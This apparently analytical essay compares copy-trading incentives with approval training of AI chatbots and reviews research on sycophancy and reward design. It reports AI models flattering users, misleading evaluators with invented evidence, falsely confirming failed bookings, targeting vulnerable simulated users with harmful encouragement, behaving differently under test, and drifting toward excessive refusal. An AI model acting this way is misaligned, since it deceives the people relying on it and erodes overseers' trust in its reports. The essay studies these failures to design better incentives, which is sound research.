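The same method could test the effect of an audience directly. Researchers could give an AI trader the same market data and goal in every run, and randomly vary one line of the prompt. In some runs the line would mention no audience. In others, researchers would tell the model that it had 10 or 10,000 followers, had just lost half of them, or ranked third or thirtieth. In another group of runs, they would tell it that followers' accounts copied every trade, since a model might become more careful if other people's savings were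 at stake. They would compare leverage, position size and the chance of a severe loss, over enough market periods that one lucky trade couldn't decide the result. Researchers can return a model to exactly the same situation hundreds of times, whereas the company that gave artificial followers to human traders could try each change only once per trader.

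## Sycophancy as a response to approval

A chatbot usually has an audience of one, who often makes it obvious what they want to hear. Suppose a user has quit their job to sell candles by subscription. They attach a business plan and ask the chatbot to explain why the plan is a great idea. It assumes 2,000 subscribers by the third month and includes no money for marketing.

Suppose a user is about to spend their savings on a candle business and asks for praise of their plan, which has no budget. A polite reply could admire the candles and then raise the missing budget, while a sycophantic one would call the plan brilliant and leave the budget out. Although the user asked for praise, they also have an interest in hearing about the problem because their savings are at stake. If they had asked for a cheerful speech for the launch party, writing the praise wouldn't be sycophantic, because nobody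 would be relying on it.

Changing an answer isn't sycophantic if there is a good reason for it. The chatbot should rate the plan more highly if the user replies that a friend with 50,000 newsletter readers will promote the candles for free, but not if the user only disagrees, which adds no information about the business. A model may also change its answer because it couldn't answer the question reliably in the first place. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) distinguished this kind of failure from sycophancy by challenging models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Llama's failures came mainly from gaps in competence and Qwen's from sycophancy, a difference that similar overall failure rates can hide.

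A sycophantic model may praise a bad plan just because it has picked up a habit of agreeing. To be deliberately deceptive, it would have to recognise that the plan is bad and praise it in order to mislead. Testers can detect the habit without knowing anything about the model's intentions. They can show it the same plan twice, change only what the user seems to hope for, and check whether the verdict changes.

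*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic when the model endorses something it should have corrected or questioned. A model that praises every plan would meet this definition. A model can also flatter someone while contradicting them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who thinks they did something wrong and a model that tells them they did what was right for them.

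### Is flattery a gamble?

As in the café example, flattery is usually safe for the model's own score, and the risk falls on users who were wrong.

Suppose 100 people each ask a chatbot whether to put $50,000 of savings into a business. Sixty of the plans would earn $20,000 each, and the other 40 would lose everything. If the chatbot praises every plan and everyone goes ahead, the average user loses $8,000. Now suppose a candid chatbot talks 30 of the 40 out of their bad plans but also talks six of the 60 out of good ones. The average user gains $5,800, and the share who lose their savings falls from 40% to 10%.

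Praise looks this harmful only when compared with candid advice. If all 100 people would have gone ahead anyway, the flattering chatbot didn't change their risk, but it increased the risk if some of them were hesitating.

Because its own score is safe, the flattering chatbot is more like a trader who makes the same trades as the other leaders than one who gambles to attract copiers, although it conforms to its users rather than its rivals. Its users are also less likely than copiers to suffer losses at the same time, because it endorses whatever plan each person brings. But if thousands of users hold the same mistaken belief, such as that a certain stock can only go up, a chatbot that agrees with all of them leaves them exposed to the same crash.

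If agreement is a way to avoid disapproval, models should agree more with users who don't want to hear objections. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found this pattern when they gave 14 models messages containing doubtful or false claims. On average, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages that signalled little openness to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those that signalled a lot. The models may have learned this from ratings, but they may also have treated the signal as an instruction about how to reply.

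### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that human ratings encourage sycophancy. All five AI assistants tested gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user questioned a correct answer, the assistants often apologised, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

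To look for the cause of sycophancy, "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of replies from a public dataset of human preferences, then estimated which features made raters prefer a reply. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthful replies.

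Sharma and colleagues then compared corrections of 266 common misconceptions with persuasive replies that agreed with them. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeable reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored an explained correction higher than the agreeable reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeable reply higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

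The human raters in this test didn't hold the misconceptions, so the false replies didn't flatter them. The raters may have chosen those replies because they found them convincing. Each false reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, which makes it far more persuasive than a chatbot's usual reply.

A larger analysis suggests that raters generally have only a weak preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded replies from three human preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had used. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

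| Preference data | Gap, all claims | Gap, mistaken moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters posing as users) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteers rating replies to their own questions) | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In all three sets, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. Some of the preference for agreement was appropriate, because users are often right. The large gap for mistaken moral claims in Chatbot Arena is more worrying, since those raters were judging answers to their own questions. But the three groups saw different questions and replies, so we can't tell from the table how much being the user matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on the data, so it's also unclear how much sycophancy would result from gaps of this size.

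When the rater is another AI model, the wording of its instructions can also encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to encourage agreement. The instructions for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. After 1,000 training steps, small Llama models trained to promote these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained to suppress them. With 20 random values, the effect went in both directions.

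### Convincing without being correct

Approval training can also reward answers that only look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages, using a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena preferences. People then had three minutes to judge each answer. Training raised the share of answers they accepted by 9.4 percentage points, but the answers were barely more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Some of the trained model's arguments relied on cherry-picked or invented evidence.

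The results were similar for code. Programmers in a pilot study had usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded a second model for passing the two easiest tests. People then became 18.3 points more likely to accept its faulty programs.

This has the same low reward risk and high follower risk as sycophancy, since a persuasive wrong answer is likely to score well and to mislead whoever relies on it. It isn't quite sycophancy, because the evaluators had no stated opinion for the model to agree with. The three-minute limit probably made people easier to fool, although ordinary users often spend less time than that checking an answer.

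### Learning whom to flatter

Hired raters usually judge answers to questions that someone else asked, so a model has few clues about who will score it. When users give the feedback, the model has more clues, because users reveal a lot about themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of training a model on user feedback. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. Each round of training used conversations with very good ratings as examples to follow and those with very bad ratings as examples to avoid.

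The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training and rarely behaved badly. Within a few rounds, it encouraged simulated therapy clients to use drugs or commit violence if they had said they wanted to. In another task, the booking system failed and users disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. This earned approval only because users rated the model before they could find out at the airport that they had no booking.

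Few real therapy clients would reward such replies. Williams and colleagues therefore made only 2% of the simulated clients vulnerable, usually by describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users and gave the others appropriate advice.

Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and harmful encouragement gains one point with each of them and loses one with anyone else. Encouraging everyone would change the average score by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96. Encouraging only the vulnerable users would change it by +0.02. Because this raises the score slightly, training can favour encouraging only the vulnerable users if the model can tell the two groups apart.

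For the whole population of users, this is a tail risk. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a tester who tried the model on 50 random users would have a 36% chance of meeting no vulnerable ones. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the problem either, since at that percentage the model's scores were about the same as before training.

The obvious remedies helped less than Williams and colleagues had expected. Even when safety examples made up three quarters of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although they improved scores on standard tests. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

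The study's main weakness is its simulated users. Williams and colleagues designed them to reward bad behaviour, so the results can't tell us how often real users reward it, but they do show that a developer can't rely on most users' good judgement to protect the rest.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users a few months later. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Urging people to act on impulse directly increases follower risk.

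OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

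Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly raised sycophancy. The company had discussed that risk for some time but had no pre-release test for it. It therefore had to choose between the encouraging results and a few testers' impressions, and it released the model based on the results.

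Approval was part of the score during training, and the company then used it again to decide whether to release the result. The user trial couldn't act as an independent check, because its participants were likely to favour the same agreeable replies as the users who had supplied the thumbs data.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Its first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on 29 April and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account followed on 2 May. In it, OpenAI promised to

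- treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user trials look good
- add tests for sycophancy
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let some users try new versions early
- announce even subtle updates.

The two accounts differ a little on the thumbs data. The first describes it as a normal part of how OpenAI trains its models, while the second describes the reward based on it as new. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the data in some other way. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reports that Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, thought this was the company's first such reward and that using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

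This episode is the best-documented case of user approval apparently making a widely used model worse, but the evidence about its cause is limited. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it didn't publish a comparison between the update and a version without the thumbs reward. Memory or one of the other changes could have mattered more.

### What flattery does to users

Cheng and colleagues tested how flattering replies affect people. They first asked 11 models for advice on personal and social questions. Among replies that clearly took a side, the models endorsed the user's action about 87% of the time, while humans did so 39% of the time. The paper describes this as 48% more, but the difference is in percentage points. They also used 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community judged that the poster had behaved badly. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In one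 of these cases, the poster had left a bag of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up.

The models also endorsed 47% of plainly harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, but this figure counts only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. A typical model gave a clear verdict on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so it endorsed roughly one in ten of all the statements.

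In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people each described a real conflict from their lives to a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Compared with the others, those it sided with became about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies higher, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The effects on people's views of the conflict were larger in the other two experiments, which used imagined conflicts. In those, it made no difference whether participants thought the reply came from a person or a machine.

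It's hard to say how much of this harm came from flattery. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral group, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. The study also measured what people intended to do after one conversation, and users who say they would come back don't always return.

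*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which people who talked to agreeable models developed more extreme and more certain views. They also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic, and preferred the agreeable models. If users return more often to a model that flatters them, a company that selects models by engagement will tend to keep the flattering ones.

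### Do newer models flatter less?

OpenAI lists less sycophancy among the main improvements in GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for its reasoning version, where lower is better. Anthropic reports that its Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6.

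Outside evidence is more mixed. *AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More*, a Russian news article by Gubailovsky, describes a Stanford study of how models' weaknesses change over time. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but the tendency to agree with users got worse. This doesn't necessarily contradict the companies, because a model can get better at resisting false factual claims while siding with users in their quarrels, and a trend across many models can hide improvement in a few.

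Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. When the models had no information about the user beyond the message itself, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. All the companies behind these models use some form of approval training, so the broad method doesn't determine how much a model flatters.

Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement in every model. The average increase was 7 points, with a range from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message. Nobody retrained the models, so they were responding to the audience within a single conversation. The results also suggest that a test without profiles will understate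 sycophancy in products that remember their users, although the profiles here were synthetic and probably more informative than a typical chatbot's memory.

Models may also behave better when they can recognise a test. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, though this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

### Refusals, hedges and wet blankets

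Approval training can also push a model in the opposite direction, towards refusing, hedging or discouraging people. Suppose someone asks whether they can take two common medicines together. Half the raters would give a specific answer a 9, and the other half would give it a 2 because they worry it might hurt someone. Almost all would give "ask your pharmacist" a 6. The bland reply then beats the specific one by about 6 to 5.5 on average, as praise beat criticism in the café example. The same training can therefore teach flattery or excessive caution, depending on the question and the raters' instructions.

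Approval can also reduce sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, the chosen answers agreed less often with users' mistaken beliefs. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o also implies that the model's main reward signal had limited flattery until the update weakened that signal.

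Hedging is harder to attribute to approval. The raters in *Relying on the Unreliable* disliked expressions of doubt, so training on their preferences should have removed hedges. Developers could increase hedging, however, by telling raters to reward caution on medical or legal questions.

A model that becomes less flattering may also become less pleasant or less useful. Along with a fall in sycophancy, Anthropic found a slight rise in what it calls "wet blanket" responses from Sonnet 5, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The two changes may be unrelated, but you'd also expect to see both if training had made the model more critical without making it much better at telling good plans from bad ones.

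Many tests of sycophancy can't detect this problem. The test Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave the 14 models contains false, disputed and unverifiable claims but none that are simply correct, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Such a model wouldn't help the candle seller, who couldn't tell that the missing budget was a real problem if the model objected to everything else too.

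## Designing rewards for agents that others follow

Platforms and AI developers can change how steeply an agent's reward rises with success, when they give the reward, what the agent and its audience see, and who bears the losses. These changes act on different causes of risk taking, so a new fee may not reduce the risk taking encouraged by a ranking that favours agents who took large risks and got lucky.

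### Flattening the reward

Suppose an agent can choose between a sure 4 points and an even chance of 0 or 10. If the reward equals the points, the gamble has the higher average reward. If the reward is the square root of the points, the sure option is better, because each additional point adds less reward than the one before. Capping the reward has the same effect but is a cruder method.

| Reward | Sure 4 points | Even chance of 0 or 10 |
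|---|---|---|
| Equal to the points | 4 | 5 |
| Square root of the points | 2 | 1.58 |
| Equal to the points, up to 4 | 4 | 2 |

A flatter reward weakens the incentive effect. In the earlier fee example, the provider earned 1,000 euros from a sure gain of 1% and an average of 5,000 from an even bet on ±10%. If the platform capped the fee at 1,000, the sure gain would still earn 1,000, but the bet would earn only 500 on average, and a wider bet would earn no more. The cap would have to apply per person, since a provider could otherwise collect a fee on each of several portfolios. The cap would also give a talented trader no reason to look for gains above 1%.

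A provider with no skill could still profit from hidden risk by making the bet that gains 1% about 99% of the time and otherwise loses everything. Under the cap, that bet earns 990 euros on average, almost as much as the sure gain.

A cap on fees also leaves agents with a reward for attracting more followers. In *Rewarding Trading Skills Without Inducing Gambling*, Plantin and Makarov (2010) modelled traders who secretly gamble to improve their reputation and attract funds. A contract prevents this only if the trader's future pay is not too convex in reputation. Traders can limit that convexity by committing in advance to leave investors a share of their future excess returns if they prove highly skilled.

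Limits on the number of copiers work in a similar way, because a trader whose slots are full can't gain more copiers from another spectacular month. But Bybit's limit jumps from 100 to 2,000 when a trader reaches the Gold level, which gives traders just below that level a new reason to gamble.

For AI models, flattening can make things worse if the score measures the wrong thing. In the version of the café example where praise and criticism both averaged 7, training on the average favoured neither. If we average the square roots of the ratings instead, praise scores 2.65 and criticism, which raters gave either a 10 or a 4, scores 2.58, so training favours praise. Candid answers often divide raters, and a flattened reward penalises them for it even when they are safer for the user.

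If raters reliably score a flattering answer above an honest one, any reward that rises with the score will also favour the flattering answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces sycophancy to the raters' preferences, not to a failure of the reward model. It suggests penalising agreement directly, which it considers relatively straightforward if agreement can be detected reliably. But users are often right, and a model penalised whenever it agrees will learn to disagree with them even then. The detector would have to recognise mistaken agreement, which is much harder than recognising agreement.

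### Paying traders later

A platform that pays before the outcome is known can only reward choices for how good they look. Makarov and Plantin (2015) studied how delaying pay could help. In their model, a fund manager and the investors both learn how skilled the manager is from the fund's returns, and money flows to managers who seem skilled. The manager can secretly add bets with any pattern of gains and losses, as long as they earn nothing on average.

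In a simplified version of the model, the manager does best by taking hidden tail risk. The manager in effect sells insurance against disasters and adds noise to the premiums so that investors can't tell where the steady returns come from.

Three things make this more tempting:

- Skilled managers can earn high returns for the risk they take, so a good record is very persuasive.
- Their skill still works with much more money, so a good reputation leads to large profits.
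- The manager is impatient, which matters because gambling can only fool investors for a while.

The model predicts that "fallen stars", who looked promising and then disappointed, are especially prone to gambling. It also predicts that high-water marks generally fail to prevent wasteful gambling when investors move their money in response to results, which followers on copy-trading platforms can do at any time. If investors never do this, a performance fee above a high-water mark doesn't encourage such gambling.

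Makarov and Plantin propose holding back the manager's pay until a date that depends on cumulative performance. A lucky gamble affects investors' beliefs less as the manager's record grows, so a manager who has to wait gains little from it. The promised pay must also keep up with what the manager could earn elsewhere, or the manager will demand a new contract. Matching outside pay could be expensive for a copy-trading platform, because a popular trader can easily start again on a rival one.

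Makarov and Plantin's result and Foster and Young's proof that no payment scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones by their returns alone can both hold, because they concern different managers. Makarov and Plantin's managers don't start out knowing more about their skill than investors do, and the contract gives them a reason not to gamble. Foster and Young's mimics have no skill to fall back on. Deferred pay should therefore work better on a capable trader who is tempted to gamble than on someone who can only gamble. About 30% of traders who made the all-or-nothing bet every month would still have a perfect record after ten years.

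Forcing a firm to defer pay can also backfire. In *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (2014), Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp consider an employee with two tasks, one with immediate results, such as winning business, and one with gradual results, such as checking risks. Mandatory deferral can make the employee more or less careful, depending on how important the first task is. On a copy-trading platform, new copiers appear at once, while poor risk control shows up later. If the platform had to delay performance fees, it might offer bonuses for attracting copiers instead, which could leave traders with even less reason to be careful.

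### Rating advice after the consequences

Developers can apply the same idea to a chatbot by asking for ratings after users learn how its advice turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a version in which another model simulates the outcome. Their main test was a shop where a customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can choose among three. Only the chatbot can see the full specifications. The customer's true score is

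- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product without the feature
- the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, for buying a suitable one.

A customer who pays twice as much as necessary for a suitable television therefore scores 0.5.

Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models and used a larger one to simulate the customer. In one version, the customer compared two conversations without learning the outcomes. In the other, it learned the outcomes first, such as whether the television met the requirement. Each version used 10,000 comparisons per task.

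With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the average true score fell below zero, so customers would, on average, have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With ratings after the outcome, both satisfaction and the true score rose. Tests with restaurant recommendations and advice on university courses gave similar results.

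They then tested the two kinds of training on 200 people, half of whom used each chatbot:

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Standard deviation of true score | 0.87 | 0.60 |
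| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The regret rate reflects whether buyers chose to return the product. People were about equally happy with the two chatbots until they learned the outcome, so immediate ratings would not have shown the difference. The second chatbot's users had better results on average, and their results also varied less, so follower risk fell.

The simulation can help even if it is sometimes wrong, because it doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims. If the chatbot tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution, the claim doesn't change the television's resolution in the simulation. But the chatbot can raise its score by steering people towards choices that the simulator overrates. If the simulator overestimated how well new cafés do, the chatbot would learn to recommend opening one.

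Checking a television's specifications is also much easier than predicting a café's takings. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with long chains of consequences would need a more adaptive simulation. Rare disasters are another problem, because a satisfaction rating can't go below its minimum however bad the outcome is. If 99 users rated advice 5 out of 5 and the hundredth, ruined by it, rated it 1, the average would be 4.96.

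The training had only a small effect on a general test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better. The original model scored 0.685, and it scored 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on simulated outcomes.

### Collecting real outcomes

Developers rely on ratings from a single session because they are easy to collect and train on, according to *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for models optimised for users' well-being. Ratings based on real consequences take more work. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's answer soon after the conversation and again when a related email, such as a booking confirmation, arrives.

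Over two weeks, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust in the answer changed for 40 of the conversations and fell for 32 of those. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that it no longer applied.

This is a small pilot, and some of the fall in ratings may have nothing to do with outcomes. Clarity ratings changed 29 times and fell every time, although the answers stayed the same. Trying to follow an answer can expose gaps in it, as one participant found with a recipe, but answering the same questions twice can also make people more critical. An email also doesn't prove that anyone acted on the advice. Most of the conversations were about homework, so the study reveals little about decisions that put savings at risk. Gebreegziabher and colleagues measured the change in ratings but didn't train a model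 on them.

It is also unclear how long to wait. Two days may be enough to reveal a wrong hotel price, but a café can take a year to fail. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, note that long-term effects are hard to trace to a model's behaviour because so much else happens in people's lives. They also warn against treating continued use as proof of benefit. Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites, moved from maximising clicks to long-term retention, but this can also reward addiction. Paying a trader a share of copied assets has the same weakness, since copiers may stay with a trader whose losses haven't happened yet.

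A developer who looks beyond users' current wants also has to decide what is good for them. Denton and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism and don't propose a single measure of well-being. In the café example, a model trained to prevent financial losses might discourage someone who understands the odds and wants to try anyway.

### Changing what people see

A platform can reduce the selection effect by changing how it ranks traders. As the example of the 200 traders showed, ranking by Sharpe ratio favours cautious traders, at least when losses aren't hidden. Hull and Qi's findings fit this, although nobody randomly assigned the ranking.

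Platforms could also combine all of a person's portfolios, including closed ones, into one record. The leader who bet on bitcoin both rising and falling would then show a return of zero. To avoid this, the leader would need a second account that the platform couldn't connect to the first. A combined record wouldn't expose someone who takes a hidden tail risk in a single portfolio, so copiers would still need to see the current holdings.

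Risk taking may also depend on what a platform shows next to the winners. In Baghestanian and colleagues' experiment, traders took the least risk when the display marked the lowest earner. A platform could try something similar by showing how other portfolios with holdings like the winners' had done, including those that collapsed.

Hiding follower counts from traders might reduce the risks they take in response to being watched. Xu and colleagues found that both gaining and losing followers led traders to borrow more, so a platform could turn off alerts about new followers and remove the count from the trader's page. Showing a rough range, such as "100 to 500", could be worse than showing the exact number, because losing one follower could move a trader into a lower range. Traders who earn fees could still estimate their audience from their income. Xu and colleagues changed the number of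 followers, not how the platform displayed it, so this remedy is untested.

For AI, the closest equivalent is to remove information about the audience from the prompt. An AI trader usually doesn't need its rank or the number of people who copy it. A chatbot may need some information about its user, but each detail helps it predict what the user wants to hear. User profiles increased inappropriate agreement in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, so a developer could supply a profile only when the request calls for it. However, users often reveal their opinions in the request itself.

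### Giving engagement less weight in training

Developers can also keep thumbs-up clicks and engagement data out of the training score, or give them little weight. Suppose

score = quality + w × approval

and a flattering answer has 1 point more approval than a candid one but 0.2 points less quality. The candid answer wins whenever w is below 0.2. But if the quality score misses the flaw and rates both answers equally, even a tiny positive weight favours flattery. A small weight is therefore safe only if the rest of the score can detect the problem.

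OpenAI's promises after the GPT-4o update mostly concerned testing and release decisions. Such checks can prevent the release of a model that has learned to flatter, but they don't remove the reason it learned to.

Getting feedback from another AI model instead of users doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* presents its results as support for feedback from explicit rules or other models, which could avoid human raters' biases. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that automated grading can also encourage agreement, though they don't claim that all AI feedback does. Developers should check what the grading instructions reward as carefully as they check human ratings.

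Leaving out user feedback also means losing reports of errors that a hired rater might never see. For example, a user might click thumbs-down because the chatbot booked the wrong flight. Developers could use such complaints to find errors without rewarding the model for approval, but they would still miss harmful answers that users like.

### Sharing the losses

The obvious remedy for a one-sided 10% fee is to make the provider also pay 10% of any loss. With 1,000,000 euros of followers' money, a sure gain of 1% would still earn the provider 1,000 euros, while an even chance of gaining or losing 10% would earn nothing on average. The all-or-nothing bet would also earn nothing on average, because its rare loss would cost the provider 100,000 euros.

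But few private traders could pay that much. Suppose the platform takes a deposit of 10,000 euros and can't collect more. The all-or-nothing bet then earns the provider

0.99 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 10,000 ≈ 890 euros

on average, so it is still attractive. The deposit would have to cover the provider's share of the worst possible loss, and a deposit that large would exclude many honest traders.

Requiring providers to invest their own savings is simpler, but the wikifolio providers who chose to do so traded a higher share of lottery-like stocks than the others. Because their stakes were voluntary, this doesn't show how a compulsory stake would affect risk taking. A provider could also offset either kind of stake with an opposite bet elsewhere.

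An AI model has no savings to lose, but a penalty in its training score can play a similar role. The penalties for wrong answers described earlier discourage guessing, whether or not the model can fear them. To discourage disasters, the penalty has to grow with the user's loss, and the training method has to preserve the differences in penalty size. The usual version of GRPO may not do so.

A trader with their own money in the portfolio automatically loses money when the portfolio does. But a training penalty for real losses depends on the same slow and incomplete information as ratings given after the outcome.

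If the company that sells the advice had to compensate users for some of the harm its model caused, it would have a reason to choose a training score that rewards more caution. But a company that is liable for bad advice and gains little from good advice may prefer a chatbot that refuses to answer. It would also be hard to decide how much the chatbot was to blame for a café's failure.

### What regulators ask for

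The main EU guidance on copy trading comes from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). Its *Supervisory Briefing* (2023) isn't binding, but it explains how national regulators should apply existing investment law to these services. ESMA generally treats automatic copying of trades as portfolio management, even if clients can set a stop-loss or have a limited time to reject each trade, because the trade goes ahead if they do nothing.

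The firm must then check that the investments suit each client. This is difficult in copy trading because the trader chooses the investments without knowing how the firm has assessed the followers. ESMA therefore expects firms to select which traders clients can copy, evaluate their trading and limit what they can do. Supervisors should also ask how the firm stops automatic copying when a trader switches to unsuitable products.

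These limits reduce followers' risk whatever the trader's motive. They would apply to a trader who suddenly moves from shares to highly leveraged currency bets, whether because of overconfidence or fees. They work less well against hidden tail risk if the firm judges suitability by past volatility.

ESMA also addresses display and pay. Past performance shouldn't be the most prominent part of a firm's communication, and it should cover the previous five years, or the whole life of a newer service, which must be at least one full year. A page that leads with the past month's winners would be hard to square with this. On pay, ESMA tells supervisors to ask whether a trader's variable pay depends on

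- the number and value of copied trades
- the number of followers
- the performance of the assets under management.

ESMA doesn't ban any of these. It asks whether the pay gives traders a reason to put their own interests first, and whether it includes qualitative criteria that encourage them to act in clients' interests. That leaves firms a lot of discretion, and the briefing doesn't require deferred pay or a personal stake. ESMA also cited this guidance in an answer about copy trading in crypto-assets, which a separate EU law covers.

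In Britain, the FCA imposes the same duty to assess suitability on firms that copy trades automatically. The service falls outside portfolio management if the client sets conditions so detailed that they fully determine each trade. Choosing only how much to invest or setting a limit on losses doesn't count as taking over the investment decisions.

The rules for AI products deal with what a product does to its users, whereas ESMA's questions about pay deal with why a trader might take risks. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. A California law in force since January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. To ask a developer questions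 like ESMA's, a regulator would need to know whether clicks, session length or return visits count towards the training score, and how heavily.
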